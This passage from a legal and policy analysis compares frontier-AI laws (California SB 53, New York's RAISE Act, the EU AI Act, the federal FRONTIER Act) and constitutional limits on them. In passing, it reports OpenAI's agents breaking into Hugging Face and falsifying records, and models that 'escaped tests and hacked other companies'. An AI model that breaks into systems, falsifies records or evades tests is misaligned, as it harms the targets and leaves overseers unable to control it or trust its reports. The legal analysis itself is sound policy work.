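A comparison with rivals helps a developer more under ordinary administrative law, which requires agencies to treat similar cases alike or explain why they have not. In *Airmark v. FAA* (1985), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Federal Aviation Administration because it had used inconsistent criteria to decide which airlines to exempt from its aircraft noise rules. Anthropic could likewise ask why the Department tolerates OpenAI's power to update its safeguards but considers Anthropic's training of new versions an unacceptable risk. The Department might have a good answer, and a court might only send the decision back for a fuller explanation. But a developer would not have to overcome *Engquist* or prove that officials wanted to punish it.

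The comparison can also support a retaliation claim. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a person alleging a retaliatory arrest could rely on evidence that police had not arrested others who did the same thing without the protected speech. For a developer, the ideal comparison would be a rival that quietly refused the same contract term and kept its other government work. OpenAI is a poor match because it signed.

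The developer could not use the administrative law argument against an export order like the one in June, because Congress has exempted those orders from the usual review. That would give it more reason to bring a class-of-one claim, but it would need to know how the government had treated its competitors' models, and Commerce does not publish the letters it sends to those companies.

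## Should legislatures write separate rules for frontier developers as a class?

A legislature can avoid many disputes over unequal treatment by writing a class-based rule, which covers every developer that meets a stated test. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have done this. Congress has not, though its members were discussing several proposals in late 2026.

### The laws in force and the bills in Congress

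California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Any developer above its threshold of 10^26 training operations must publish a report on matters such as intended uses when it releases a new frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which the National Law Review describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

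Legislators weakened the bill to reduce opposition. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the changes, which included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping independent audits planned for 2030. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides. Descriptions written in 2026 give the same thresholds as the enacted text.

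Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended act uses California's thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the lower figures. Large developers must also register with a new state office. In September, Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch," according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

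Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, requires evaluation by an outside party. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California and New York both considered this requirement and removed it.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," though the developer can present evidence that its model does not. European officials can also designate a smaller model. Developers of either kind of model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the act that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses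 and would not change this threshold.

No federal statute regulates frontier developers as a class. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 comes closest by directing the Department of War to write security requirements for the AI it buys, but those requirements bind only companies that choose to sell to the military.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers and a new Commerce Department official to oversee them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

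| | Who is covered | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may imminently die or be badly hurt | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 in the same emergencies | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
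| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, or designated | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations; more duties by revenue and AI spending | Required | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Pending |

The state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the RAISE Act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). SB 53 has the same condition. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify some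 records, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the break-in had to be reported. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list loss of control without requiring death or injury, which is a clear improvement.

### One developer under four laws

Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a model with 400 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations. If Larkspur sells the model in Paris, it must meet all the EU duties for systemic risk. In San Francisco and New York, it has no duties under the frontier laws, because the run uses only about half as many operations as those laws require. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it either.

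The next year Larkspur trains a model with a trillion parameters on 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The company has annual revenue of $300 million and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. Both states now require it to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but not to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is too low. If Larkspur ignored those duties, California couldn't fine it under SB 53, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

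The FRONTIER Act would treat Larkspur more strictly. The Act's middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so the company would need a framework and an annual independent audit. Larkspur would not reach the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and where a licensed outside body continuously assesses the developer.

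Outsiders often can't tell which laws apply to a company because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic was not on that list, but it has published a compliance framework under SB 53, and Chip Dispatch names it among the companies that New York expects to register.

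### The model, the use or the company?

Critics objected to computing thresholds long before these laws passed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, arguing in part that a small specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related objection, that a threshold nobody can update may become obsolete. Larkspur could train a small model on its large model's outputs and get much of the same ability with a fraction of the computing.

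Legislators could regulate uses instead of developers. The same weights can summarize recipes or help choose targets for an air strike, and a rule about air strikes would apply whichever model the military bought. Use-based rules work well when the user makes the dangerous decision. They do much less to prevent theft of the weights or an accident during an internal test, since neither involves a customer. A hospital that buys a model also can't retrain it to remove a hidden tendency.

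Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which Carnegie published in June 2025. They would base coverage mainly on characteristics of the company, such as whether it spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability as developers find other ways to improve models. Many of the risks also come from what a company does across all its models, such as how well it guards its research and how it uses unreleased systems. Startups and university labs are also unlikely to cross a spending threshold by accident.

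The Hugging Face break-in, which happened a year after the paper, is good evidence for this approach, because a rule that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered it.

One objection to entity-based rules is that dangerous abilities can be cheap to develop. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million, although CSIS notes that the work leading up to it probably cost much more. A company that copies an existing capability can spend far less than the first developer. Supporters of entity-based rules can answer that new dangers usually appear first at the companies spending the most, so regulators who watch those companies get some warning. But a warning doesn't stop a small company from releasing a copy, and once anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can recall them, whatever duties the law places on the original developer.

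A developer might also avoid a spending test by moving research into a separate company or labeling it as ordinary engineering, so the law has to include affiliates' spending and define carefully which spending counts. The test may also cover a company that spends heavily on systems that rank advertisements but has no frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act avoids that last problem by covering only developers of frontier models, then using revenue and spending to determine which of them face the heavier duties. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, defended this as a way to cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The combination seems better than either test alone, but it would still miss a cheap and dangerous model trained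 below 10^26 operations. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but, according to the sponsors' summary, not lower them. The European power to designate individual models handles such a model better, but it gives officials more discretion over particular companies.

### Can the law make developers talk?

Most of these duties require developers to say or publish something, and the First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. The government has the most freedom to compel speech when it requires plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the missing information. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial"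 information about its services, so the requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted purposes besides preventing deception, such as health and safety.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed this rule. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court ruled five to four against the state. The notice was about services the state provided, not the centers' own, and abortion is a controversial subject. But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

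The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and how they moderated that content. The court held that this probably compelled companies to express views on politically charged questions, which called for strict scrutiny. It suggested that the state could have required less, for example by asking companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories. California settled the following year and gave up those requirements.

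SB 53 is safer than that law in most respects. Whether a developer tested its model's ability to help someone make a virus is a fact about a product, and the danger is physical. The duty to assess catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, because experts disagree sharply about how dangerous frontier models are. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, partly because it forced them to give opinions. California can reply that those reports concerned harm from content, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own methods and describe them in their own words. The law would be harder to defend if it made every developer publish a warning that its product might kill thousands of people.

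xAI has tested a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians, whatever their size, to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any. A developer that could identify a particular dataset and explain how a rival would use the information would have a better claim.

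Another California law required labels on AI-altered election videos. A maker of parody videos sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, partly because the required label would have filled the screen in his videos. No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

European courts would test these duties for proportionality rather than choose a level of scrutiny. They ask whether a measure suits a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether its burden is out of proportion to its benefit. A developer there would mostly argue about cost and trade secrets, not about whether a risk assessment is an opinion.

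### One national rule or many

Congress could override state AI laws with a federal law, and it has considered several versions. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge those laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for people who use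 AI, or laws protecting children. Its sponsors say the ban covers "new" obligations but also name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so it is not entirely clear which state laws would survive.

A September draft in the Senate would also override state laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three House members took the opposite view of preemption in November. Their SAFE AI Act, published only as an outline, would set a national minimum and let states do more, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

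Developers can fairly complain about having to meet different reporting deadlines for the same incident. But the three state laws are already similar, so a single standard would save less work than the phrase "fifty-state patchwork" suggests. Overriding the state laws would also reduce public protection if the federal law were weaker. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, whereas SB 53 protects employees who report them.

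### Who should set the limits?

The government's supporters argue that elected officials, not vendors, should set limits on military AI. Amodei was not elected, and a company could just as easily forbid uses that most citizens want. This is a strong argument for legislation but a weaker one for letting the Department decide alone. An "any lawful use" term enforces only the limits Congress has written, and there are few for AI. In its defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated a policy of keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could write similar rules for autonomous weapons, and they would bind the military whichever company supplied the model.

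The class-based laws would not prevent a dispute like the one between Anthropic and Hegseth. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity," and the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

A second group wants closer public control because a few companies make decisions that affect everyone. Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," pointing to models that had escaped tests and hacked other companies. The evidence from 2026 supports her on internal testing. But regulators would need the staff to use any new power. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the June draft would have raised the annual budget of the government's AI testing center from $15 million to $100 million, which is still far less than the companies it would examine spend.

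Others think existing law is enough because the military can enforce its contracts, victims can sue for negligence, and prosecutors can charge hackers. These remedies work reasonably well after an ordinary injury, but they have gaps for autonomous systems. The main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A lawsuit also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. John Bailey takes a middle position in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

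Opponents of special powers worry about how officials will use them, and they can point to the Department's use of Section 4713 against Anthropic. But officials also stretch old powers when they lack a suitable new one, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June. A narrow emergency power with a deadline and a hearing would probably be harder to abuse than an old power stretched to fit.

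### What the public could lose

Rules aimed at developers can also affect people who have never dealt with one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Agencies have instead bought location data from commercial brokers, arguing that a purchase is not a search. A federal agency that wanted to identify everyone at a protest could use a model to match the phones there to home addresses, link those to social media accounts, and write a profile of each person, all in an afternoon. This once required a large staff, and the expense limited such surveillance even where it was legal.

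If the purchase is lawful, an "any lawful use" term allows all of it. A developer's refusal may then be one of the few remaining obstacles, and a law that barred developers from refusing would remove it. The protesters would lose a safeguard in a dispute they had no part in. They might never find out, and they would struggle to bring a case without evidence that the agency had watched them.

Usage restrictions are still a poor substitute for privacy law. A company can drop them when it needs revenue, and an agency can hire a competitor. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for many government purchases of personal data, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would protect people whichever model the government used. But until Congress passes one, there is a good case against compelling developers to supply models for surveillance.

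Regulation can also create new ways to watch people. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors could see the largest developers' unredacted records at any time, and those records may include customers' conversations. The sponsors don't address this in their summary. A statute could require developers to remove customers' identities before assessors see the records, and bar assessors from passing conversations to the police without a warrant.

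California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which makes it hard for voters to judge whether the companies or the regulators are doing their jobs.

### Which constitutional faults remain?

A class-based statute solves the problem of missing authority, because officials enforcing it act with Congress's approval. It also removes much of the due process problem. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a property owner objected that Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without giving it a hearing. The Supreme Court held that no individual hearing was required, because people affected by a general rule can protect themselves through politics. A developer still needs a hearing when officials apply the statute to it, for instance if it and the officials disagree about how much computing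 it used.

Equal protection would rarely be an obstacle either. A threshold of 10^26 operations is only a rough proxy for danger, but rational-basis review allows rough proxies. A bill of attainder claim would be weak as long as the law imposed safety duties and did not punish past conduct.

Retaliation is harder to rule out, because frontier developers are so few that a legislature could choose thresholds that covered only one of them. The Supreme Court addressed a similar risk in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court struck down the tax without finding any bad motive, because a tax on so few publishers could become a penalty on them. To rely on this case, an AI developer would have to show that the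 law burdened its speech in a comparable way, which is easier for a rule about what chatbots may say than for one about securing model weights.

A class-based law can also be too vague. The FRONTIER Act would have outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could disagree about how to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, yet violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could reduce this problem by specifying the tests a developer must run.

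The bill's emergency power would let the government use a general law against one company. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, without advance notice if there was no time for it. The first order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless renewed. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify either order there, and courts could then review the result. This process is far better than the letter Anthropic received in June, although a court that treated a model's release as speech might require the government, rather than the developer, to go to court first.

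The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as export control or a supplier's untrustworthiness, could still use the older statutes. If Congress wants the new safeguards to protect a developer that has quarreled with the government, it will have to amend those statutes as well.
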